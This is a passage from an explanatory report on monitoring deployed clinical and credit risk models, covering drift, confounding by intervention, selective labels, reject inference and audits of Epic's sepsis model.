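A single chart would give a false alarm once every 28 years, which is more caution than most hospitals need. With a separate chart for each of 20 strata, a hospital would get a false alarm about every 17 months. Changes also take longer to detect in small strata. A ward with 25 alerts a month has a standard deviation of 8 points, and with the allowance and threshold scaled to match, its chart would need about 18 months to detect the same fall.

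A threshold that works at one hospital may not work at another. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020) set charts to a fixed false-alarm probability in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, and note that results depend on a hospital's case volume and baseline failure rate. In Roy and colleagues' simulations, false alarms and missed changes varied much more between randomly generated sets of patients than between diseases. A deployer should therefore set its threshold using its own data from a stable period, ideally more than one.

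Monthly averages are a crude way to check calibration, because each case has its own predicted risk. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) proposes a CUSUM chart that compares two explanations of the outcomes, one in which the predictions are right and one in which they are wrong in a specified way. Suppose a lender wants to know if the true odds of default have become twice what its model predicts. Doubling the odds raises a borrower's predicted risk from 10% to 18.2%. A default then adds log(0.182/0.10), or 0.60, to the chart's running total, and a repayment adds log(0.818/0.90), or −0.10. If the model is right, the decreases from repayments outweigh the increases from defaults, and the total stays near zero. The method needs only the predictions and outcomes, so a deployer can use it without access to the vendor's model.

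The same charts can monitor a language model that grades other models' drafts. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes a CUSUM chart of how often clinicians disagree with the grading model on audited cases. More disagreement may mean that the grading model, the system it grades or the mix of patients has changed. An alarm on any of these charts is a reason for staff to check whether a data feed failed, the vendor installed an update, the patients changed or the hospital began coding diagnoses differently.

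### Evidence on drift

The largest of three recent studies, *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025), examined the Care Assessment Needs score. The US Veterans Health Administration uses this score to identify patients at high risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. The study covered 27.8 million yearly scores for 7.2 million veterans, with outcomes from 2017 to 2021. The agency began using this version of the score in January 2019, so the researchers calculated scores for all years with the original formula. They counted patients in the top tenth of scores as high risk.

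PPV fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, corresponding to 18,288 additional false positives. Accuracy, sensitivity and AUROC did not change notably, but calibration worsened among the patients with the highest predicted risks. The researchers found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores. PPV then fell to 15.7% for the December 2019 scores, whose outcomes they measured in March 2020, and to 14.3% for the December 2020 scores. They link the decline to the COVID-19 pandemic. To isolate its effect, they compared the 2019 and 2020 scores, but the drop between those two years accounts for only 1.4 of the 4 percentage points and 7,122 of the 18,288 additional false positives.

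Much of the fall in PPV occurred because the share of veterans who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, while the score still labeled a tenth of veterans high risk. With the original sensitivity and specificity, the lower event rate alone would have reduced PPV to about 14.9%. The model ranked patients almost as well as before, but staff who relied on the label would still have found fewer real cases among the people it selected. The agency also tracks the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Among those who received the care, the share who were false positives rose from 61% to 69%.

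An earlier study, *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024), also found a stable AUROC alongside other changes. Using about 370,000 cases from two German hospitals, the researchers trained models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury on earlier years and tested them on later ones, up to 2021. The deployment was simulated, and no clinician saw the predictions. Many of the researchers worked for Dedalus, a health-software company.

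AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium at one hospital and slightly for sepsis at the other, but stayed stable for kidney injury. The researchers suspect that the labels explain the difference. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes, which change with coding practice, while the kidney injury labels came from fixed clinical criteria. At the first hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis was equally common in both years.

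Cabanillas Silva and colleagues concluded that the changes did not reduce the models' clinical usefulness. They measured usefulness as net benefit, which counts true alerts and subtracts false ones at a weight set by the alert threshold. The first hospital's sepsis threshold was a risk of 2.67%, which implies that catching one real case offsets about 36 false alarms. At that weight, five more alerts per 100 patients barely change net benefit, though they might matter to the nurses who have to answer them.

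*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four AI systems at one large health-care organization that made predictions for actual patients over 18 to 24 months, with no change to the models or their thresholds. The table gives results from before launch, the first six months and the later period. A calibration slope of 1 is ideal. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme and exaggerate the differences in risk between patients.

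| System | AUROC | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Risk from medical images | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

For the deterioration and sepsis systems, calibration clearly worsened in the first six months, while AUROC was still within the margin of error of its original value. A hospital that monitored only AUROC would have noticed the decline later. The imaging system fits this pattern less well, because its AUROC fell early and by more than that of the other systems. Staff may have prevented some of the events that the sepsis and deterioration systems predicted, which would make those systems' calibration look worse than it was.

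Worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in patient demographics. An event log can show both problems immediately, whereas confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days and outpatient diagnoses took 2 to 8 weeks. The associations come from one organization, and Kopanitsa, the author, does not name the systems or their vendors. Kopanitsa presents the paper as a conceptual and methodological contribution rather than a definitive evaluation of particular systems, so its size estimates may not apply elsewhere.

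### Versions that change before outcomes arrive

All three studies held the model fixed, but vendors often change theirs. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counts four Google models in seven weeks. The models differ in price and speed, so they were not simply successive replacements, but *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon arrived on September 30 and that Neon, announced on November 18, replaced it in the Gemini app. By November 18, a deployer whose outcome takes 90 days would have had no complete results for Argon. With a 30-day outcome, it would have had results only for advice given in the first 19 of Argon's 49 days. A lender that waits two years to label a loan may never be able to judge a version while it is still in use.

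Before using a new version, the deployer can run it on the saved inputs from old cases whose outcomes are known. Both versions are then tested on the same cases, so the comparison depends only on those where they disagree. Suppose the old version flagged 400 of 500 past sepsis patients and the new one flags 410, catching 30 whom the old one missed and missing 20 whom the old one caught. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five.

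Replay tests the new version on past patients, who may differ from current ones. It cannot show how staff would respond to the new advice, and it fails if the new version needs an input that nobody stored. It can also overstate the performance of a model that the vendor trained on the same cases, so Mass General Brigham would have to leave out the roughly 250,000 encounters used to train its sepsis model. For free-text advice, reviewers have to grade the new drafts because the old grades apply to different text.

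The other response is to use an early substitute outcome. Feng and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts 30-day survival, which a hospital could check against survival at five days. A lender could count payments missed in the first three months instead of defaults within two years. Meanwhile, both can monitor the inputs for unusual changes, as lenders do with the population stability index. However, a change in inputs does not show whether the advice has become worse.

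A substitute can mislead if the new version differs from the old one mainly in the later outcomes. A credit model might flag borrowers who will miss their first payments but not those who will run into trouble in the second year, and the three-month figures would look excellent. The link between early and final outcomes can also change, for example if the lender starts offering new borrowers a payment holiday. Feng and colleagues accept a looser link than a drug trial would require, because a false alarm does less harm here. As older loans mature, the lender can check how well their three-month figures predicted the two-year ones.

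## When the advice changes or hides the outcome

An outcome ledger can test a system's predictions only if it records the outcomes being predicted. Acting on the advice can change those outcomes. When a doctor gives antibiotics because of an alert, the patient may never develop sepsis, and the alert looks like a false alarm in the ledger. A decision can also hide the outcome. For example, a lender that declines an applicant never learns whether that person would have repaid.

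### Confounding by intervention

Suppose 100 of a hospital's 1,000 patients would have a dangerous event under ordinary care. The system flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100. Doctors treat the flagged patients, and the treatment prevents the event in 30 of the 60. The table compares what would have happened under ordinary care with what the ledger shows.

| | Ordinary care | In the ledger |
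|---|---|---|
| Flagged, event | 60 | 30 |
| Flagged, no event | 140 | 170 |
| Not flagged, event | 40 | 40 |
| Not flagged, no event | 760 | 760 |
| PPV | 30% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| Specificity | 84% | 82% |
| Negative predictive value | 95% | 95% |

The system made the same predictions in both columns, but treatment moved 30 patients from the first row to the second, which halved the PPV. This distortion is called confounding by intervention, and it grows as the treatment gets better. If doctors had prevented all 60 events, the PPV and sensitivity would both be zero. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, prefer the name "interfering medical interventions", because the predictions are not confounders in the strict statistical sense.

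AUROC can also fall when doctors act on a model's predictions. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, took a published hospital model with an AUROC of 0.86 and simulated doctors who treated more of the patients it flagged. As the extra treatment became more common and more effective, the AUROC fell to as low as 0.24, far worse than chance, although the model never changed. Nearly all the remaining events were among patients with low scores.

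A hospital that plots its PPV on a CUSUM chart could therefore get an alarm soon after a successful launch, and might retire a system that was preventing harm. Retraining the model on the new outcomes can also make things worse. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the score, repeated retraining can settle on a score of 30%. The patient then gets milder treatment, which leaves the actual risk at 30%, so the model looks accurate.

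### Correcting the figures

Ansari and colleagues propose a correction that adds the prevented events back. It uses these terms:

- P(D) is the share of all patients who had the event after launch.
- P(A) is the share of patients with an alert, and P(not A) is the share without one.
- P(D | A) and P(D | not A) are the event rates in those two groups.
- CE(M) is the causal effect of the system on the event rate, meaning the rate with the system minus the rate there would have been without it. It is negative if the system prevents events.

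The corrected measures are

PPV = P(D | A) − CE(M) / P(A),

sensitivity = 1 − P(D | not A) × P(not A) / (P(D) − CE(M)),

specificity = P(not A) × (1 − P(D | not A)) / (1 − P(D) + CE(M)).

In the example, the event rate is 7% with the system and would have been 10% without it, so CE(M) is −0.03. The PPV is 0.15 + 0.03/0.20, or 30%. The sensitivity is 1 − (0.05 × 0.80)/(0.07 + 0.03), or 60%. The same correction returns specificity to 84%.

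CE(M) is hard to calculate because nobody observes the event rate without the system. Ansari and colleagues multiply the share of patients treated after launch by the treatment's average effect on those patients, then subtract the same product for the period before launch. Suppose that before launch, doctors treated 10% of patients and lowered those patients' event rate by 10 percentage points. After launch, they treat 25% and lower the rate by 16 points. CE(M) is then (−0.16 × 0.25) − (−0.10 × 0.10), or −0.03.

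The negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged patients who do not have the event, needs no correction because the method assumes that the system influences treatment only through its alerts. Under that assumption, unflagged patients get the same care and have the same outcomes as before. The assumption could fail if the absence of an alert reassures doctors and they give some unflagged patients less treatment. Events would then rise in that group and the NPV would fall.

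The method also assumes that the system affects outcomes only through the treatment, and that the hospital has estimated the treatment's effect without bias. The data cannot confirm the second assumption. Doctors may treat the sickest patients for reasons that nobody records, which would make the treatment look weaker than it is. The error in PPV is the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert. With the example's 150 extra treatments and 200 alerts, overstating the treatment's benefit by 4 points would raise the corrected PPV from 30% to 33%. If the treatment requires a bed in an intensive care unit that is already full, the system can change who gets a bed but not how many people do, so the error is close to zero.

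Ansari and colleagues tested the correction only in simulation, with 1,000,000 patients and 100 clinicians who varied in how much they used the alerts. When the alerts raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points, the uncorrected sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%. The corrected figures stayed close to the true values. The researchers could check this because they had generated the true outcomes, but a hospital will not be able to make the same check. The method also handles only one prediction per patient or hospital stay, so it does not yet fit a sepsis model that updates its score every 15 minutes.

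A more basic limit is that very different systems can produce the same outcome records. The 30 events among 200 flagged patients could come from a system with a PPV of 30% and a treatment that works half the time, or from a system with a PPV of 15% and a treatment that does nothing. A hospital that assumes its treatment works will calculate the higher PPV even if the treatment does nothing, so it needs separate evidence about the treatment.

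### Accurate predictions that do harm

A harmful system can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a cancer center that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients because of its side effects. The center builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center stops treating the patients who would benefit most.

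The example has no patient counts. To illustrate the effect, suppose there are 100 patients of each kind and radiotherapy helps only those with fast-growing tumors.

| | Slow-growing tumors | Fast-growing tumors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, everyone treated | 70 survive | 40 survive | 0.65 |
| After, only slow-growing tumors treated | 70 survive | 20 survive | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUROC rises because the two groups' outcomes now differ more. In the earlier example, treatment prevented 30 events, but the alert's AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.62. Accuracy after launch therefore cannot show whether a system helps patients.

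Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, some models harm patients while their AUROC holds steady or rises. The proof assumes one yes-or-no characteristic, doctors who previously treated either everyone or no one, and an unchanged mix of patients. High accuracy before launch does not rule this out. In their numerical experiments, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, even without unusually strong treatment effects.

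In the same setting, someone who knows how doctors previously treated patients can use the change in AUROC to detect harm, because only one group's treatment changes. If patients with a poor outlook have lost a treatment, a rising AUROC means that they are doing worse. The researchers suggest this method for reviewing systems that hospitals introduced without proper testing, but do not recommend it for new ones. Even this use is limited, because few hospitals have treated everyone or no one.

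Calibration has a similar problem. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch, either it did not change anyone's treatment or the changes had no effect. In the example of 1,000 patients, a well-calibrated system would have predicted an average risk of 30% for the flagged group, but only 15% had the event because treatment prevented the rest. Stable calibration is reassuring for a system that only informs planning, but it may mean that a system intended to prevent events is not preventing them.

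Credit scores can also help cause the defaults they predict, because a lower score makes borrowing harder or more expensive. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, measured this using a rule that counts several credit inquiries within 14 days as one. For consumers whose inquiries fell just outside the 14 days, each extra inquiry counted lowered their score by five points on average, although their credit reports were otherwise the same as those of consumers just inside. The lower score raised default by 3.2 percentage points over two years among consumers with earlier negative marks, but had no effect on default among those with clean records.

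For this second group, Duarte and Fonseca estimate that at least 13% of the relationship between scores and default is self-fulfilling. They also show that a scoring company would want to limit self-fulfilling defaults if its goal were accurate forecasts, but not if its goal were to separate defaulters from everyone else. AUROC measures separation, so a lender that chooses its scores by AUROC may favor scores that cause these defaults.

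### Selective labels in lending

A lender sees repayment only for the applicants it approves, a problem known as selective labels. Suppose it approves 700 of 1,000 applicants and 35 of them default, a rate of 5%. The lender's records are consistent with any default rate from 3.5% to 33.5% had it approved everyone, depending on how many of the other 300 would have defaulted.

The system's sensitivity is even less certain. If a declined application counts as a flag, the system caught anywhere from none to 90% (300 of 335) of the people who would have defaulted. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives bail as another example, since judges can see whether a defendant reoffends before trial only if they release that person. Hospitals face the same problem when only patients with a suspicious scan get a biopsy.

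Judging the model on approved applicants alone is misleading, because they are the ones it considered safest. The best evidence on the size of the error comes from Monedo, an online lender that approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) compares these with 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the normal way. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the normally approved loans and 66% of the random ones. Estimates of a model's AUROC based only on approved applicants had a typical error of 0.12, about the difference between a mediocre model and a good one.

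Selective labels also affect comparisons between groups. In the consumer-loan data used in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021), people from disadvantaged regions made up 21.7% of applicants but 19.7% of those who received loans. Their outcomes were therefore missing slightly more often than other people's. A lender that compares default rates by region can only compare the people it lent to, and how they differ from the people it declined may vary by region.

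### Reject inference

Reject inference assigns assumed outcomes to declined applicants so that the lender can train or test a model on all applicants. The simplest method, extrapolation, trains a model on approved applicants and uses it to predict which declined applicants would have defaulted. Another method, parceling, groups declined applicants by score and assigns each group a default rate, usually somewhat higher than that of approved borrowers with similar scores.

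Extrapolating from approved applicants to declined ones is reasonable if the lender based its decisions only on information in its records and approved some people similar to those it declined. It fails when loan officers use information that nobody wrote down. For example, an officer might decline some applicants with good scores because of a worrying phone call. Approved applicants with the same scores had no such call, so their repayments are a poor guide to how the declined applicants would have repaid. This is one reason to record why staff override the advice. Even complete records do not help if the lender declined everyone below a certain income, because it has no similar borrowers to learn from.

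Another statistical approach needs a fact about every applicant that predicts default but played no part in approval. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, reanalysed a published credit-scoring study and a much larger dataset and found no usable fact of this kind in either. The problem is general, because a lender that is good at its job uses whatever predicts default when deciding whom to approve.

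Specialists have long disagreed about whether reject inference is worth doing. *Reject Inference* (2025) reports that some attribute any benefit to pure chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate gains. Kozodoi and colleagues could test this properly because they had data on Monedo's random loans. They compared nine correction methods with ignoring declined applicants. The table shows four of the ten results. The last column gives the share of bad loans if the lender approved the 20% to 40% of applicants with the best scores.

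| Method | AUROC | Bad loans among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore declined applicants | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label all declined applicants as bad | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Kozodoi and colleagues' own method | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Only four of the nine methods ranked better overall than doing nothing, three of them only barely. The researchers' own method labels only a carefully selected part of the declined group. They conclude that the potential gain in training is modest and that better testing is more promising. For testing, they gave each declined applicant a probability of default based on an existing score, many times drew good or bad outcomes at random from those probabilities, and averaged the results. This reduced the typical error in AUROC from 0.12 to 0.01. The result comes from one lender with highly automated decisions, and in simulations the method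 was less accurate when staff overrode the model for reasons not captured in the data.

Repeated retraining can also distort the training data. In *Principled Bias Detection and Mitigation across the ML Data Lifecycle*, Scarone (2026) simulated ten rounds of lending in which each round's decisions shaped the next model's training data. In one dataset, the true default rate was 22.0%. Training only on approved applicants reduced the share of defaulters in the training data to 17.1%, while extrapolation raised it to 26.8%. Two other inference methods kept it close to the true rate.

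Extrapolation nevertheless looked best by the usual measures. In every test, it had the highest accuracy and recall (also called sensitivity) of all seven strategies, beating even one that used everyone's true outcomes. Part of its training data was the model's own guesses, which are easy for the next model to reproduce. Scarone calls this an "illusion of improvement", and it would have misled a lender that chose its method by accuracy.

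### Comparing the remedies

Deployers can recover some of the missing information by experiment or by statistical adjustment.

| Remedy | What it identifies | Main cost | Ethical objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold advice from random patients | True PPV and sensitivity, and the effect of the advice | Events that the advice would have prevented | Some patients go without help that may work |
| Approve a small random share of declined applicants | The default rate among people the lender normally declines | Losses on the extra loans | Some borrowers take on debts they cannot repay |
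| Introduce the system in stages | The effect of the system on outcomes | A slower launch, with no comparison after it ends | Some wards wait for a system that may help |
| Adjust statistically for treatment | True accuracy or the effect of the system, if the assumptions hold | Detailed records and expert analysis | A hidden error may keep a harmful system in use |

Randomly withholding the advice gives the clearest answer. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example sees 10,000 patients and hides the advice for a random 500. The system still scores them silently and flags about 100, of whom about 30 have the event. The estimated PPV is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 40%. Alerts would have prevented about 15 events among these 500 patients. The hospital can also compare event rates with and without the advice, which gives CE(M) directly, but it would need about 1,350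 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 7%.

Randomizing alerts is technically manageable. In *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts*, software inside the Epic health record randomly assigned patients with acute kidney injury to either a visible alert prompting staff to reconsider certain drugs or a silent alert that was only logged. *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support* (Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues, 2021) describes quick randomized comparisons of alert designs at NYU Langone Health. Comparing two designs is easier to justify than giving some patients no alert, but it shows only which design is better.

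Ansari and colleagues object that withholding may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on a system and its use has become standard care. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues acknowledge that withholding "appears ethically tenuous", but argue that it is often the more ethical choice. Their example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Women without a score may miss out on aspirin, but if every woman gets one, the next version is trained on data from women whom aspirin protected and may underestimate the risk for every later patient.

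Under simplifying assumptions, Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues prove that the total loss from withholding scores and from prediction errors need only grow with the two-thirds power of the number of patients. Eight times as many patients means four times the total loss, or half as much for each patient. Large hospital groups can therefore withhold scores with a smaller loss per patient than small hospitals. The group without scores must be chosen at random. Patients who received a score but no treatment can't serve as this group, because doctors had reasons not to treat them.

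The case for withholding alerts from some patients is strongest at launch, with a planned end date. Before anyone has shown that the alerts help, patients without them may lose nothing, and at the cancer center they would have been better off. Once there is good evidence that the alerts help, each additional month of withholding them is harder to defend.

Lenders can run the equivalent experiment by approving some applicants they would normally decline. If the lender in the earlier example approved a random 5% of its 300 declined applicants, it would make 15 extra loans. If six of those loans defaulted, the estimated default rate would be 40% among the declined applicants and 15.5% among all applicants. The confidence interval for the overall rate would still be wide, from about 9% to 23%. With ten times as many applicants and the same proportions, it would narrow to about 13% to 18%.

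Scarone found that approving 2% to 5% of declined applicants was enough to reveal the effects of selective labels with almost no loss of model accuracy. But the loans themselves can be expensive. Monedo historically approved 20% to 40% of applicants. If that held during its experiment, the figures of 39% and 66% imply that roughly three-quarters or more of the people it normally declined would have fallen seriously behind.

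The experiment can also harm borrowers. In the lending model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a default lowers a person's credit score while a rejection leaves it unchanged, so someone who is approved and defaults ends up worse off than someone who is declined. Duarte and Fonseca's results suggest that the lower score may then cause further defaults among people with earlier negative marks. But the experiment also gives loans to some people who can repay and whom the lender would have wrongly declined. A lender could limit the harm by making the test loans small or choosing only applicants just below its cutoff, but it would then learn little about larger loans or riskier applicants.

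Some lenders may not need an experiment, because their loan officers already differ in how many applications they approve. Suppose a lender assigns applications to officers at random. One officer approves 600 of 1,000, and 18 of those loans default. Another approves 800 of 1,000, and 58 default. If the second officer would also have approved everyone whom the first did, the 200 additional applicants had 40 defaults, a rate of 20%. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops this idea for training models and tests it on 10,459 approved home loans by hiding some of the known outcomes. The approach costs almost nothing, but each entry must identify the officer, and the records show nothing about applicants whom every officer would decline.

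Staggered introduction is often the easiest experiment for a hospital to accept, because few hospitals can launch a system everywhere on the same day. The hospital chooses at random which wards start first and compares them with wards that are still waiting. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial that randomizes caregivers in groups the best way to show that a prediction model is safe to use. The hospital needs enough wards for a meaningful comparison, and its analysis has to account for the tendency of patients on the same ward to have similar outcomes.

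The usual alternative is to compare outcomes before and after launch, which mixes the system's effect with everything else that changed. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* found that only 12 (21.4%) of the before-and-after studies it reviewed had accounted for seasonal influences. *Association of an HIV-Prediction Model with Uptake of Preexposure Prophylaxis* found more prescriptions of preventive HIV medication after a hospital added a model to its alerts, but the study overlapped with the COVID-19 pandemic, and the effect was hard to separate from existing trends.

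Such a trend can also make the corrected PPV wrong. Suppose the event rate falls from 10% to 7% after launch, but also falls from 10% to 8% on wards still waiting for the system. The system's effect is then −0.01 rather than −0.03. With the same alerts and events as before, the corrected PPV is 20% rather than 30%, and the sensitivity is 50% rather than 60%. But staggered introduction would not help a lender with selective labels, because applicants declined at the waiting branches have no repayment record either.

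Causal adjustment uses the records of ordinary care, so nobody has to go without advice. It compares treated and untreated patients who are otherwise similar. The records must include everything that affects both treatment and outcome, and some similar patients must have gone untreated. The second condition becomes harder to meet as doctors trust the system more. If they treat every patient with a high score, the hospital has no untreated high-risk patients for comparison.

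Feng and colleagues compared adjustment with randomized treatment in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned readmission, where doctors could arrange an early follow-up appointment. Monitoring that ignored the effect of treatment was the fastest method when the model deteriorated for all patients, but among the slowest in some other cases. Randomizing follow-up led to faster detection only when the change affected patients given an appointment, which was the option doctors chose less often. For this model, the researchers favored checking for overconfident predictions with an adjusted method that works even if doctors treat every high-risk patient. This method is harder to interpret than PPV and still assumes that the records contain every reason for treatment.

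Vendors could also build models that predict the outcome under each treatment, which *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends for intensive care. Such a model might estimate a patient's risk at 30% without antibiotics and 15% with them, and the hospital could check the prediction for the care the patient received against the recorded outcome. The ideal training data come from randomized trials, which exist for only some treatments.

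A hospital can run an experiment at launch and use the result to adjust its figures later. Suppose a staggered introduction shows that the system lowers the event rate by 3 percentage points and raises the share of patients treated by 15 points, so that one event is prevented for every five extra treatments. If doctors later pay less attention to the alerts and the increase in treatment shrinks to 10 points, the hospital can estimate that CE(M) is now about −0.02 and correct the PPV. This assumes that the treatment works as well as before and that doctors still choose similar patients. Both assumptions become less certain as more time passes after the trial.

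## Hospital audits of sepsis alerts and imaging AI

Several American health systems have checked Epic's sepsis model against their own patients' outcomes, mostly in one-off studies rather than ongoing records. Dutta and colleagues call it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that, by Epic's count, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals used the second version in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations still used the first.

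### The first version

Epic built the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters from 2013 to 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation, and reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on 38,455 stays at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019. Their audit, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), found an AUROC of 0.63. With alerts at a score of 6 or above, the published totals give these counts:

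| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The sensitivity was 33% and the PPV was 12%. Of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time. Those are the patients an alert could most plausibly have helped, and staff would have had to answer about 38 alerts to reach each one.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's range comes from the outcome label. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way learns to recognize patients whom doctors already suspect have sepsis, so it can score well without finding the ones they miss. The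 first version also used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor's suspicion could raise the score directly.

The university paraphrases Singh as saying that Epic's analysis was not wrong, and quotes the explanation, "We differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis." Singh still thought that a definition based on billing codes was imprecise and had little clinical meaning. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

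Other results support Singh's account. Dutta and colleagues cite a study at another hospital that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes and measured an AUROC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range. At Michigan, Kamran and colleagues measured a much lower AUROC when they excluded scores from after the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

The label does not explain everything, because the model's AUROC also varied between hospitals that one research team judged by the same method. Patel and colleagues list AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for nine hospitals in one network, so even the highest was below Epic's range. Sepsis occurred in about 12% of stays at the two hospitals with the lowest AUROCs and in 4% to 5% at the two with the highest. The model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once, according to Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on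 hospital factors*. Very sick patients can look much like patients with sepsis, so they are harder to rank.

### Two county emergency departments

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston during 2023. Most of the patients were Hispanic or Black. The alert threshold was 6, as in the Michigan audit, but only 4.9% of visits produced an alert, compared with 18% of the Michigan stays.

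The table shows how the results changed with the period in which sepsis had to occur.

| | Any time during the stay | Within 6 hours after the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Alert, sepsis | 2,253 | 550 |
| Alert, no sepsis in the period | 4,930 | 6,633 |
| No alert, sepsis | 3,180 | 3,180 |
| Sensitivity | 41.5% | 14.7% |
| PPV | 31.4% | 7.6% |

The second column treats 1,703 patients who had both an alert and sepsis as false alarms, because the sepsis did not fall within the six hours. Counting them as missed cases instead would give a sensitivity of about 10%. Half of the 2,253 alerts for patients with sepsis came after the sepsis began, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The paper also reports that the other half came within six hours before onset, which does not fit the count of 550, so the short-window figures are less certain than those for the whole stay.

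The model may not be the only cause of the late alerts. The software displayed an alert only when someone opened the patient's chart, so a score could cross the threshold some time before anyone saw a warning. A hospital that stores both the time of the score and the time of the display can tell how much of the delay came from the model and how much from the workflow.

### The second version at four health systems

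In 2022, Epic released the second version, which uses a different type of model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* tested it on 227,091 encounters at the University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University, Emory Healthcare in Atlanta and MetroHealth in Cleveland. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients before launch.

Epic told the researchers in a Microsoft Teams meeting that its model's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86. Dutta's team cites a vendor figure of 0.84 to 0.88, so customers may not all see the same one. To compare the sites, the researchers chose a threshold at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The last row below is calculated from their figures.

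| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases excluded | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |
| Sensitivity if excluded cases count as missed | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

The AUROCs broadly match Epic's, and two of the four are higher. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC but a lower PPV than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients.

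One hospital should not copy another's alert threshold. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases at Emory's threshold of 37, and Emory would have had many more false alarms at Michigan's threshold of 14.

Epic recommends ignoring the model's scores during a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, because they are unreliable before then. The researchers therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. This is reasonable for judging the scores that the model is meant to give, but a hospital that wants to know what share of all its sepsis patients will get a useful warning has to count these patients too. At Michigan, including them lowers the share from 60% to about 42%. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that doctors did not need an alert.

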